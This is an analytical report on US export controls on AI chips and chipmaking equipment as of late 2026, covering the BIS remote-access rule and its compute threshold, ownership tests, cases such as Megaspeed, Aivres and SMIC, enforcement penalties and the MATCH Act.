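A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in someone else's data center. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as importers of AI chips. Data centers there supplied computing power to Chinese customers, although some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China. Chinese companies also rented from American cloud providers. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese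 company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several others.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test. BIS decides applications case by case and allows no license exceptions. Because of an executive order, the rule uses the term "super intelligence" where one would expect "artificial intelligence".

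TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore provide these customers with 757 H100s without passing the threshold, but not 758. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware:

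| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive in a year without a license, but it is still enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At that rate, 757 H100s running continuously would finish the training in about five months.

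Because TPP measures speed, the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without exceeding it, but renting 1,000 for a week would exceed it, even though the year-long rental would provide about 36 times as much computing.

### Linked data centers and customers' customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. Suppose a cloud company provides Chinese customers with 500 H100s at a site in Japan and another 500 at a site in Germany. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold on its own. If the sites are linked, their total of 15.8 million puts the company over the threshold.

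Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That could make compliance easier, but an operator could also split its Chinese business among several unconnected sites to keep each below 12 million.

The rule also applies when the data center's direct customer is not Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers that train models for companies in the restricted countries or provide models to them. If a start-up run from London rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai, the rule could apply to the data center even though the Shanghai company never uses the chips itself.

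To show that it did not know of such a use, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

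These checks cover more companies than the license requirement does. A careful data center would report a Chinese investor's 10 percent stake in a customer because it is direct ownership, but the stake would not give the customer a Chinese parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement as covering firms "owned or controlled by" people or companies in the restricted countries. That description is probably too broad, because BIS's summary limits the requirement to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in those countries.

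A data center can need a license long after it has received its chips. If it begins providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, BIS treats this as a transfer within the country, and whoever owns or operates the equipment must get a license. National Law Review (2026) adds that a seller who ships without a license must tell the recipient about this requirement. If the recipient later sells the equipment, the new owner is also responsible, despite having had no part in the original sale.

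Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before the rule was published have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Applying by that date is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period, and that many contracts do not give operators the right to demand the necessary information from their customers.

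### Recommendations are exempt

The data-center requirement has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose which products or videos to show. The exporter must notify BIS, and the data center's Chinese customers must not use the computing power for anything else. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

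The exemption could be valuable to a company like ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendations. BIS granted it because it considers these systems less of a threat to national security. That is fair for the software, but a cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. A chip seller abroad would have trouble detecting this breach of the "exclusively used" condition. The data center's operator is better placed to notice, because training a large model usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, whereas demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people online.

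### Five destinations and foreign chip designers

The same rule required exporters to get licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever owns the buyer. Exports of these chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary now need a license both because of where the subsidiary is and because of where its parent is headquartered. If the subsidiary is in a country such as Japan, which is not on the list of destinations that need a license, an export can still need one because of the headquarters test alone.

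In the five countries, ownership can also remove a license requirement. The new requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. These reports list the parties, their ultimate parents, the products, their TPP and the quantities. An American cloud company can keep equipping its Malaysian subsidiary without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The data-center requirement still applies, so the American subsidiary cannot freely rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Holland & Knight reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates that exempts only transactions among preapproved companies.

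BIS also uses ownership to decide whose chips a foreign foundry can make. A foundry must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-center chips unless it can show otherwise. A Federal Register notice from April 2026 describes three ways to do so, which rely on an approved designer, an approved packaging company or a designer that meets the criteria for being "authorized". Under the November rule, the designer must generally be approved or authorized itself if it or its ultimate parent is located in China, certain other restricted countries or one of the five added destinations.

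Without the headquarters test, a Chinese group could register a design company in Singapore, send its plans to a foundry in Taiwan and have the packaging company vouch for the chips. National Law Review points out that foundries must now check the designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. The change also affects companies with no Chinese connection. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

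Checking corporate ownership would not identify every chip designer that works for someone else. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched one found in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei, and Huawei was not known to be its parent. BIS later put Sophgo on the Entity List.

### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

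For years BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. On that view, a company in Shanghai that uses a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of a calculation. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

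BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the bill implied that BIS needed a change in the law, and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

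BIS has a strong legal basis for controlling new shipments. It has long required licenses for goods because of how the buyer will use them, and renting out the chips is one such use. BIS also has some basis for regulating chips already abroad, because the regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use. A data center's switch from Malaysian to Chinese customers could reasonably count as such a change.

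The case for requiring a license is weakest for data centers that have always served Chinese customers. Their use does not change when they continue to serve them, yet BIS tells them to get a license within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition that license would lift. The stated penalty for not getting one is "future export restrictions", which BIS could probably impose on later shipments even if it had no power over the service itself.

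Companies may struggle to get a court to decide the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so the question is more likely to come up when BIS tries to punish someone. The rule could also change for political reasons before then. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule is already binding, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

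### Was renting already illegal?

BIS says some of these rentals have needed a license since 2023. The older rule covers chips that are "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS now interprets a data center's chips as being "for" a Chinese company if that company rents more than half of the computing power, even if someone else bought the chips. It says companies that violated the requirement should report themselves.

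National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past projects "contestable". The Legal 500 article contradicts BIS, saying that export controls did not prevent foreign data centers from serving Chinese customers before November 2026.

BIS's reading fits the wording of the 2023 rule in an extreme case. If a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips solely to fulfill a contract with one Chinese customer, the chips can reasonably be described as being for that customer. But the 50 percent figure would have been hard to guess, and BIS's published advice suggested that rentals were lawful. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to data centers that train AI models for Chinese companies could raise a red flag, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence. That warning would have been odd if the same shipments had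 already needed a license whenever a Chinese customer was the main user. The preamble to the November rule also describes the remote-access restriction as "new".

BIS would therefore have a difficult case against an operator that had relied on its earlier advice, and an easier one against an operator that had set up a separate company to disguise who was paying for the chips.

The two requirements also cover different data centers. If a Chinese company rents 4,000 of a data center's 10,000 H100s, it uses only 40 percent of the capacity, so the 2023 rule, as BIS reads it, would not apply. But those 4,000 H100s total 63 million TPP, five times the new threshold. If a Chinese company rents 500 of the 600 H100s in a small data center, it is well below the new threshold, but the 2023 rule applies on BIS's reading because the company is the main user.

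### Megaspeed

The ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, has been in dispute since 2025. The company began as part of 7Road, a Chinese games company, and separated from it in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating. Nvidia replied that it had looked into Megaspeed and found that it was owned and run outside China, with no Chinese shareholders and no sign of diverted chips.

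The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that the US government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restriction list. Megaspeed's Chinese origin and large purchases are well established. The claims that a Chinese company still controls it and that its chips went to China remain allegations, which neither an investigation nor a reported wish to list the company proves.

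If Megaspeed is independent, Nvidia's partners did not need a license to supply its data centers in Southeast Asia before November 2026, unless BIS is right about main users. If a Chinese company was its ultimate parent all along, all of those shipments needed a license. Nvidia's statement about shareholders does not fully settle whether Megaspeed is independent, because a shareholder of record may hold shares for someone else. The statement also does not show where Megaspeed's managers run the business, which matters for the headquarters test even if no Chinese company owns a share.

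The dispute over Megaspeed's ownership matters less for new shipments. Chips going to a Singapore-run company in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia now need a license regardless of who owns it, and BIS can ask about the company's owners and customers when it reviews the application.

### American subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Like the Affiliates Rule, the headquarters test does not stop a Chinese group's American subsidiary from buying advanced chips inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) confirms that even the bureau's worldwide controls do not cover shipments into the United States.

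The best-known example is Aivres, a California server company with ties to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS added Inspur to the Entity List in March 2023 and several of its subsidiaries two years later, but it cannot list an American company. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres had sold 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, for a data center that would serve INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The newspaper put Inspur's stake in Aivres at about a third, although other reports call Aivres an Inspur subsidiary.

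Those reports do not prove that the sale violated export controls. License requirements at the time depended mainly on the buyer and the destination. Indosat was not a Chinese company, and Indonesia was not yet a destination that required a license. The size of Inspur's stake in Aivres would have made no difference, because Aivres was selling the chips rather than acquiring them for its own use abroad. The parties could still face legal problems under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule if INF Tech was to use more than half of the data center's computing power.

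The same sale would need a license today because of the destination alone. If the whole system served INF Tech, it would also be far above the data-center threshold:

32 × 2,592,000 ≈ 82.9 million TPP

That is almost seven times the limit. The November rule thus addresses this kind of resale by restricting where the chips go and who uses them, but Aivres can still buy them.

An American subsidiary of a Chinese group could also keep its chips in California and let its parent use them over the internet. National Law Review concludes that the new rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent more than 12 million TPP without a license in Virginia but not in Japan. The US government has more ways to monitor a data center on its own territory, but the customer can still use the computing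 power for the same purposes.

### Small rentals, minority stakes and hidden owners

A Chinese company can also spread its rentals among unrelated data centers abroad. Five centers could each provide 757 H100s, nearly 3,800 in all, without any passing the threshold. Training one large model across the five would be slow, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data, but the company could run separate experiments or serve a finished model from each. BIS might regard the sites as linked if the company connected them with its own software, though the operators might not know about each other.

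The headquarters test is also hard to apply to a firm with several minority owners. It seems to follow a single line of ownership up to one parent, whereas the Affiliates Rule adds owners' stakes together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30 percent of a firm run from London, Chinese owners would hold 90 percent of it, but none would clearly be its parent. The firm's data center would have to report its owners to its chip suppliers, who would have to decide whether those owners counted as the firm's parent. BIS could help by publishing a definition of "ultimate parent" that covers joint control.

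If a Chinese founder personally owns a company whose headquarters really is in London, the founder's shares alone do not appear to create a license requirement, because a person is not a parent company. The customer checks should still reveal the founder's ownership, since they cover ownership and control by individuals in China.

The checks may not reveal an owner who hides behind a nominee, because the chip seller relies on what the data center operator has found out, and the operator relies largely on what its customer says. Usage records are harder to fake than ownership documents. If the people who log in, set the workloads and pay the bills are all in Shanghai, the operator has good reason to doubt a share register that shows only owners in London.

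## Chipmaking tools, memory and materials

A company that sells to Chinese chip factories does not always need to know who owns them. Some goods need a license for every buyer in China. Some need one only if the factory makes advanced chips, and others only if BIS has listed the buyer. Ownership matters most for this last group, which includes much of what a factory needs to make older chips.

### What an unlisted affiliate can buy

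The table covers sales in December 2026 by an American supplier to a Chinese chip company that belongs to a listed group but is not itself on the Entity List.

| Input | What the license requirement depends on | Can the affiliate buy it without a license? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing equipment | Country | No |
| Older manufacturing equipment | Factory's output; listed buyer | Yes, if the factory makes only older chips |
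| Spare parts and components | Country, for parts designed for controlled tools; otherwise factory's output and listed buyer | Often |
| Design software | Country, for the newest transistor designs; otherwise mainly listed buyer | Usually |
| High-bandwidth memory | Country | No |
| Wafers and chemicals | Mainly factory's output and listed buyer | Usually, if the factory makes only older chips |

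An unlisted affiliate has little advantage over its listed parent in buying advanced equipment or high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a control on this memory in December 2024, in the same rule that extended US controls to more foreign-made tools. The memory control covers memory from South Korea, which makes most of the world's supply, because the factories there use American equipment. Memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of the processor, which has its own controls.

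Whether a part needs a license depends largely on its design. A component made specially for a controlled machine needs a license for any buyer in China, but an ordinary valve or pump does not. Chinese toolmakers also need such parts, and BIS has listed the vast majority of these toolmakers, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, Chris McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. McGuire helped develop chip controls at the White House and State Department and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

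Suppliers can sell most chip design software to unlisted Chinese customers without a license. For about five weeks in 2025, the main suppliers could not, because BIS had sent them letters requiring licenses for China generally. During that time they did not need to work out whether a customer belonged to Huawei or Biren, since they needed a license either way. BIS withdrew the letters in July as part of a trade deal.

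BIS has few country-wide controls on wafers and chemicals. In December 2024 it listed several Chinese companies that make them, including Jiangsu Nata Optoelectronic Material and Shandong Feiyuan Gas. The listings restrict what these companies can buy but not what they sell to Chinese factories.

### When the factory's output decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at an advanced factory in China, Macau or any other Country Group D:5 destination. This requirement applies regardless of who owns the factory, so exporting to a new subsidiary with an unfamiliar name requires the same license as exporting to its parent.

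A factory counts as advanced if it makes logic chips at 16 nanometers or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers (McGuire gives 144), or sufficiently dense DRAM, the working memory in computers. An exporter that does not know whether a factory makes such chips still needs a license to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the Commerce Control List. A separate rule restricts how Americans can support advanced factories, so American toolmakers have stopped servicing machines there.

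Under these controls, exporters don't have to trace owners, but they do have to know what goes on inside a factory. Many machines can make both older and newer chips, and a factory can change its process after they arrive. A factory's technology level may also depend on how officials measure it. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis give the example of the memory maker CXMT. The 2022 controls covered CXMT's DRAM, but in 2023 BIS changed how it calculated the spacing between circuit lines. The new figure put CXMT just outside the controls, although its process had not changed. CXMT also renamed the process "19nm". BIS has since replaced that measure with others, such as the size of each memory cell.

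### Two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge

The same SemiAnalysis article described two neighboring SMIC factories joined by an enclosed bridge. An automated overhead track could carry wafers across, so the buildings worked as one factory, but export controls treated them as separate. One was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other, whose operator said it ran only older processes, could import equipment suited to either kind of work.

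A wafer could therefore start in the listed building, cross the bridge for a step on a newly imported machine and return. The machine would never move, so the delivery records would show nothing wrong. Patel and colleagues clearly believed this was happening, but they did not report seeing restricted wafers on the unrestricted machines. The bridge shows only that SMIC could move wafers between the buildings.

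If it did happen, the sale of the machine might already have needed a license, because a machine that works on advanced chips is being used to produce them, whichever building it is in. But the requirement applied only if the supplier knew about this use at the time of the sale, and SMIC had a strong incentive to say that the second building made only older chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on some of this in December 2024, within about five weeks of the article. It applied its footnote 5 designation to SMIC, its main Beijing companies and its South China company. It also adopted a presumption of denial for license applications to supply them, except for some equipment for SMIC's older factories that use 200-millimeter wafers. BIS told exporters to treat a physical connection, such as a bridge, between a customer's building and an advanced factory as a red flag. A supplier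 that knows of a bridge now has to ask what crosses it, but BIS does not automatically treat the two buildings as one factory.

In 2024, SemiAnalysis found the same arrangement elsewhere, with an unlisted factory being built across the street from a listed one. A year later, McGuire still reported unlisted Huawei-linked factories across the street from listed ones, so the December 2024 changes evidently did not end the practice.

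### Foreign-made tools and footnote 5

Before December 2024, a machine made abroad was usually outside the Entity List controls unless more than 25 percent of its value was controlled US content. American toolmakers used this rule too. According to Patel and colleagues, Lam Research could not ship a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese factory, even one on the Entity List, if no Americans took part.

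BIS responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the tools that already needed a license for all of China. The other covers a wider range of equipment, including older machines, but only if a company with a footnote 5 designation is involved. Under both rules, a foreign-made machine is subject to the EAR if it contains any US content or a single chip made with US equipment. McGuire says this is nearly impossible to design around because every chipmaking machine contains advanced chips.

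BIS gave footnote 5 to 16 companies that month, nine of them newly listed. Their unlisted affiliates do not inherit it while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Suppose SMIC wants an older etching machine that needs no license for China as a whole. It could order the machine through its listed South China company or through SMOC, its big unlisted factory company in Shanghai. Assuming that SMOC makes only older chips, and that a foreign-made machine has less than 25 percent US content, the results are:

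| Machine comes from | Sold to SMIC's South China company | Sold to SMOC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | US license needed | No US license |
| Malaysia or South Korea | US license needed | No US license |
| Netherlands or Japan | No US license | No US license |

If the Affiliates Rule returned, SMOC would face the same requirements as the South China company. A Dutch or Japanese supplier could still sell to either.

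### Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers

The Netherlands and Japan appear in the last row because BIS exempted items from 33 allied countries from both rules. The Biden administration hoped these governments would tighten their own controls instead, but they have done so only in part. McGuire explains that Dutch and Japanese controls on China as a whole largely match the American ones, but still allow sales of some deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. The two governments restrict some additional tools for advanced Chinese factories, whereas the United States restricts everything. The Netherlands and Japan also place few limits on components for Chinese toolmakers.

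The difference in servicing may be the most valuable of these. American companies cannot maintain machines at advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* confirms that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including machines they could no longer sell there. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. Continued servicing also limits what any new sales ban could achieve by itself, because China has already bought so many machines.

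South Korea is not one of the 33 countries. A Korean toolmaker needs a US license to sell to a footnote 5 company if its machine meets the conditions, and Korean memory makers need one to send high-bandwidth memory to China. Korean toolmakers can sell older equipment to Chinese companies without the footnote, including unlisted affiliates, unless the machine is subject to the EAR for some other reason. Korean suppliers therefore face more US restrictions than Dutch or Japanese suppliers but fewer than American ones.

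The differences have moved business from American companies to their competitors. McGuire cites a congressional investigation into sales to Chinese customers that American companies could not supply. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from these customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by 50 percent. Some of the increase would presumably have happened anyway, because these customers were expanding, but American companies would very likely have won some of the additional sales.

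Allied governments sometimes follow an American lead. According to Amuse on X's opinion newsletter *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the United States had been licensing two older ASML lithography machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its rules and took over the licensing.

### The main chipmakers in late 2026

The buyer's ownership matters most for **SMIC**. At least five of the group's entries have footnote 5 and a general presumption of denial, while seven others, including those for its older Shenzhen and Tianjin companies, allow case-by-case review in some circumstances. McGuire objects that this lets several of the group's listed companies keep receiving equipment. SMIC describes its three big unlisted factories, in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, as 28-nanometer plants. If that is true, the factory-output control does not apply to them. McGuire says there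 is evidence that they are working well below 28 nanometers, but does not describe it. A factory working at 22 nanometers would also be well below 28 nanometers but still outside the control.

**Yangtze Memory (YMTC)**, by contrast, mainly makes products with far more than 128 layers, so any factory that makes them is advanced, whoever owns it. If the new third-phase company in Wuhan makes the same kind of memory, an American supplier needs a license for everything it sends there, and it hardly matters that YMTC owns only 50.19 percent of the company. YMTC did not receive footnote 5 in December 2024, so the return of the Affiliates Rule would not pass that footnote to the new company through YMTC. McGuire asserts, again without details, that YMTC uses its subsidiaries to obtain restricted equipment. Wuhan Xinxin, the foundry that YMTC is giving up, does have footnote 5, but a special license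 exception lets it receive some less sensitive equipment without an application.

**CXMT** was not on the Entity List in November 2025, and nothing since suggests that BIS has added it. The Affiliates Rule would therefore not restrict its factories in Hefei, Beijing and Shanghai, because they have no listed parent. American suppliers have to go by the factory-output control instead. CXMT began mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM in September 2026, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. It uses DUV machines, printing each fine pattern in several passes. A factory that makes such memory almost certainly counts as advanced, but a supplier still has to find out which CXMT building makes it.

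**Hua Hong** was also apparently unlisted when BIS acted against two of its factories in April 2026. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that BIS sent letters to at least a handful of equipment companies, believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The letters stopped certain shipments to Fab 6 in Shanghai, where Hua Hong's Huali unit was developing a 7-nanometer process, and to a site called 8a, thought to be under construction. Officials also wanted to keep the equipment from reaching Huali by other routes.

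These "is-informed" letters let BIS impose a license requirement quickly, without writing a rule. BIS sent similar letters to Nvidia and the large American toolmakers in 2022 and later turned them into regulations. It does not appear to have issued a regulation for Hua Hong, and a letter binds only the company that receives it. An American supplier without a letter would still need a license if it knew that Fab 6 made advanced chips, and it could not easily claim not to know after Reuters described the 7-nanometer work in March.

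The letters are less able to stop sales of machines made abroad. McGuire welcomed them but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they covered sales by American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. He was right to raise this, because a company without a footnote 5 designation can still buy older equipment from a factory in Malaysia. Hua Hong might also turn to foreign or Chinese toolmakers.

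### Penalties for sales to SMIC

The biggest enforcement case over SMIC did not involve hidden owners. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied had shipped about $126 million worth of ion implanters to a listed Chinese company without licenses. These machines fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows.

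BIS did not name the customer in its announcement, but Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* identifies it as SMIC and several listed subsidiaries. The 56 violations ran from November 8, 2020, to July 18, 2022. The earliest came before SMIC's listing in December 2020, but BIS had told Applied in a September letter that it needed a license for certain sales to SMIC.

Applied partly built the machines in Massachusetts, then finished and tested them in South Korea. It argued that the work in South Korea had transformed them into Korean products that were not subject to the EAR. BIS replied that "substantial transformation", a customs-law test, does not appear in the EAR. It considered the machines still American when they left Korea, so it saw no need to calculate their US content. BIS also cited internal messages in which Applied's staff worried about delays, license denials and losing SMIC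 to competitors.

The settlement requires audits and bans Applied from exporting for three years, but BIS has suspended the ban as long as Applied meets the conditions. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) adds that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. The employees responsible for the shipments have left the company.

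Manufacturing Dive reports that GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, paid a $500,000 fine in 2024 for sending $17.1 million worth of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, which the publication describes as a SMIC subsidiary. The fine was about 3 percent of the value of the goods, compared with 200 percent for Applied, largely because GlobalFoundries had reported the shipments itself. SJ Semiconductor has its own Entity List entry, so GlobalFoundries needed a license whether or not SMIC owned a stake in the company.

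Both cases show that BIS will punish sales to companies it has named on its list. But if Applied had sold the same machines to an unlisted SMIC factory that made only older chips, there might have been no violation.

### The case for controlling the whole country

McGuire argued in November 2025 that the United States should stop relying on lists of companies to control equipment that can make advanced chips. He wanted BIS to list every affiliate of the main Chinese chipmakers, but thought even this could not keep up with how fast China builds factories and rearranges companies. Once a machine is in China, the buyer can move it between buildings, and a foreign supplier will rarely find out. A license requirement for every buyer in the country removes the need to know who owns the factory or what it makes.

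He mainly proposed banning all equipment that can handle 300-millimeter wafers, the size every advanced factory uses. BIS already restricts all DUV lithography machines and other equipment for certain factories, and he wanted to extend those controls to the whole country. He also proposed ending the exemption for allied countries, except those whose governments adopted equivalent controls.

As evidence, McGuire points to five restricted Chinese chipmakers that were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, Pensun and Si'En. But BIS listed the last three only in December 2024, after nearly all of those sales, so this is better evidence that BIS lists companies too late than that listed companies evade the controls. The Hua Hong case supports him more directly, because he named Huali's 7-nanometer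 work as a problem in November 2025 and the letters went out five months later.

The equipment industry replies that broad bans would cost it sales and help its Chinese competitors. China provided 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a bigger share for Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Some of that money pays for the research that keeps these companies ahead. The article cites an estimate by Bernstein, a broker, that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. ASML calls a ban a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

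Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had already rejected much of this in 2024. American toolmakers were coming off some of their best years, with record Chinese orders. Applied's chief executive said the company had outgrown the market even though the rules shut it out of more than 10 percent of Chinese demand. Lam lost its largest Chinese memory customer in 2023 and recovered within a year. SemiAnalysis also argued that China would replace foreign tools regardless of US policy, because the Chinese government subsidizes local toolmakers and presses factories to buy from them.

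Toolmakers' good years under the earlier rules are weaker evidence than they look, because Chinese companies were buying heavily partly in expectation of tighter controls, and a ban on all 300-millimeter equipment would remove far more sales than those rules did. The industry's argument about substitution is also weakened if Chinese toolmakers tripled their share while foreign companies could still sell most equipment, since open sales then did not prevent substitution.

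China could replace some types of tool much faster than others, and Patel and colleagues suggested setting the controls accordingly. Western companies would keep competing in equipment that China can nearly make already, while the United States and its allies would jointly restrict the rest. Lithography is the clearest candidate for restriction. China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by early 2026, VietTimes reports, and could build only about five a year itself. Replacing them at that rate would take nearly 70 years, although China would certainly build faster if it had to.

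A ban would also affect many factories that make no advanced chips. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without more DUV machines. McGuire sees this limit as a benefit because he fears that China will dominate the market for older chips, but someone who wants only to slow China's progress in AI chips would see it as a drawback. Country-wide controls seem well suited to lithography machines, which China cannot replace soon, but a ban on all tools for 300-millimeter wafers would do considerable harm to ordinary chip production for a less certain gain.

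### Bills in Congress

Congress may impose part of McGuire's plan itself. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban sales of certain DUV lithography machines to anyone in China. It would also require a license, with a presumption of denial, for equipment going to the factories, subsidiaries and affiliates of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. A subsidiary formed next year would be covered automatically, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. An early version of the bill also banned sales of a type of advanced etching tool throughout China, but lawmakers dropped that ban in committee.

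Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes the bill as a shift from controlling single factories to controlling companies and their affiliations. The bill would cover both SMIC buildings regardless of their addresses or declared processes. For a joint venture such as YMTC's in Wuhan, the result would depend on how the final text defines an affiliate.

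The bill would also press allied governments to match American controls. The Senate version gave them 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90, and the House version gave them 240. After that, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' machines. The Dutch government, members of the Dutch parliament and the European Union have all objected, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

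By early December 2026, the MATCH Act was much closer to becoming law, though it had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Negotiators softened the servicing rules, so ASML and others would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The permission requirement could matter as much as the ban on new sales because China already has so many machines.

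The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whoever the buyer is.

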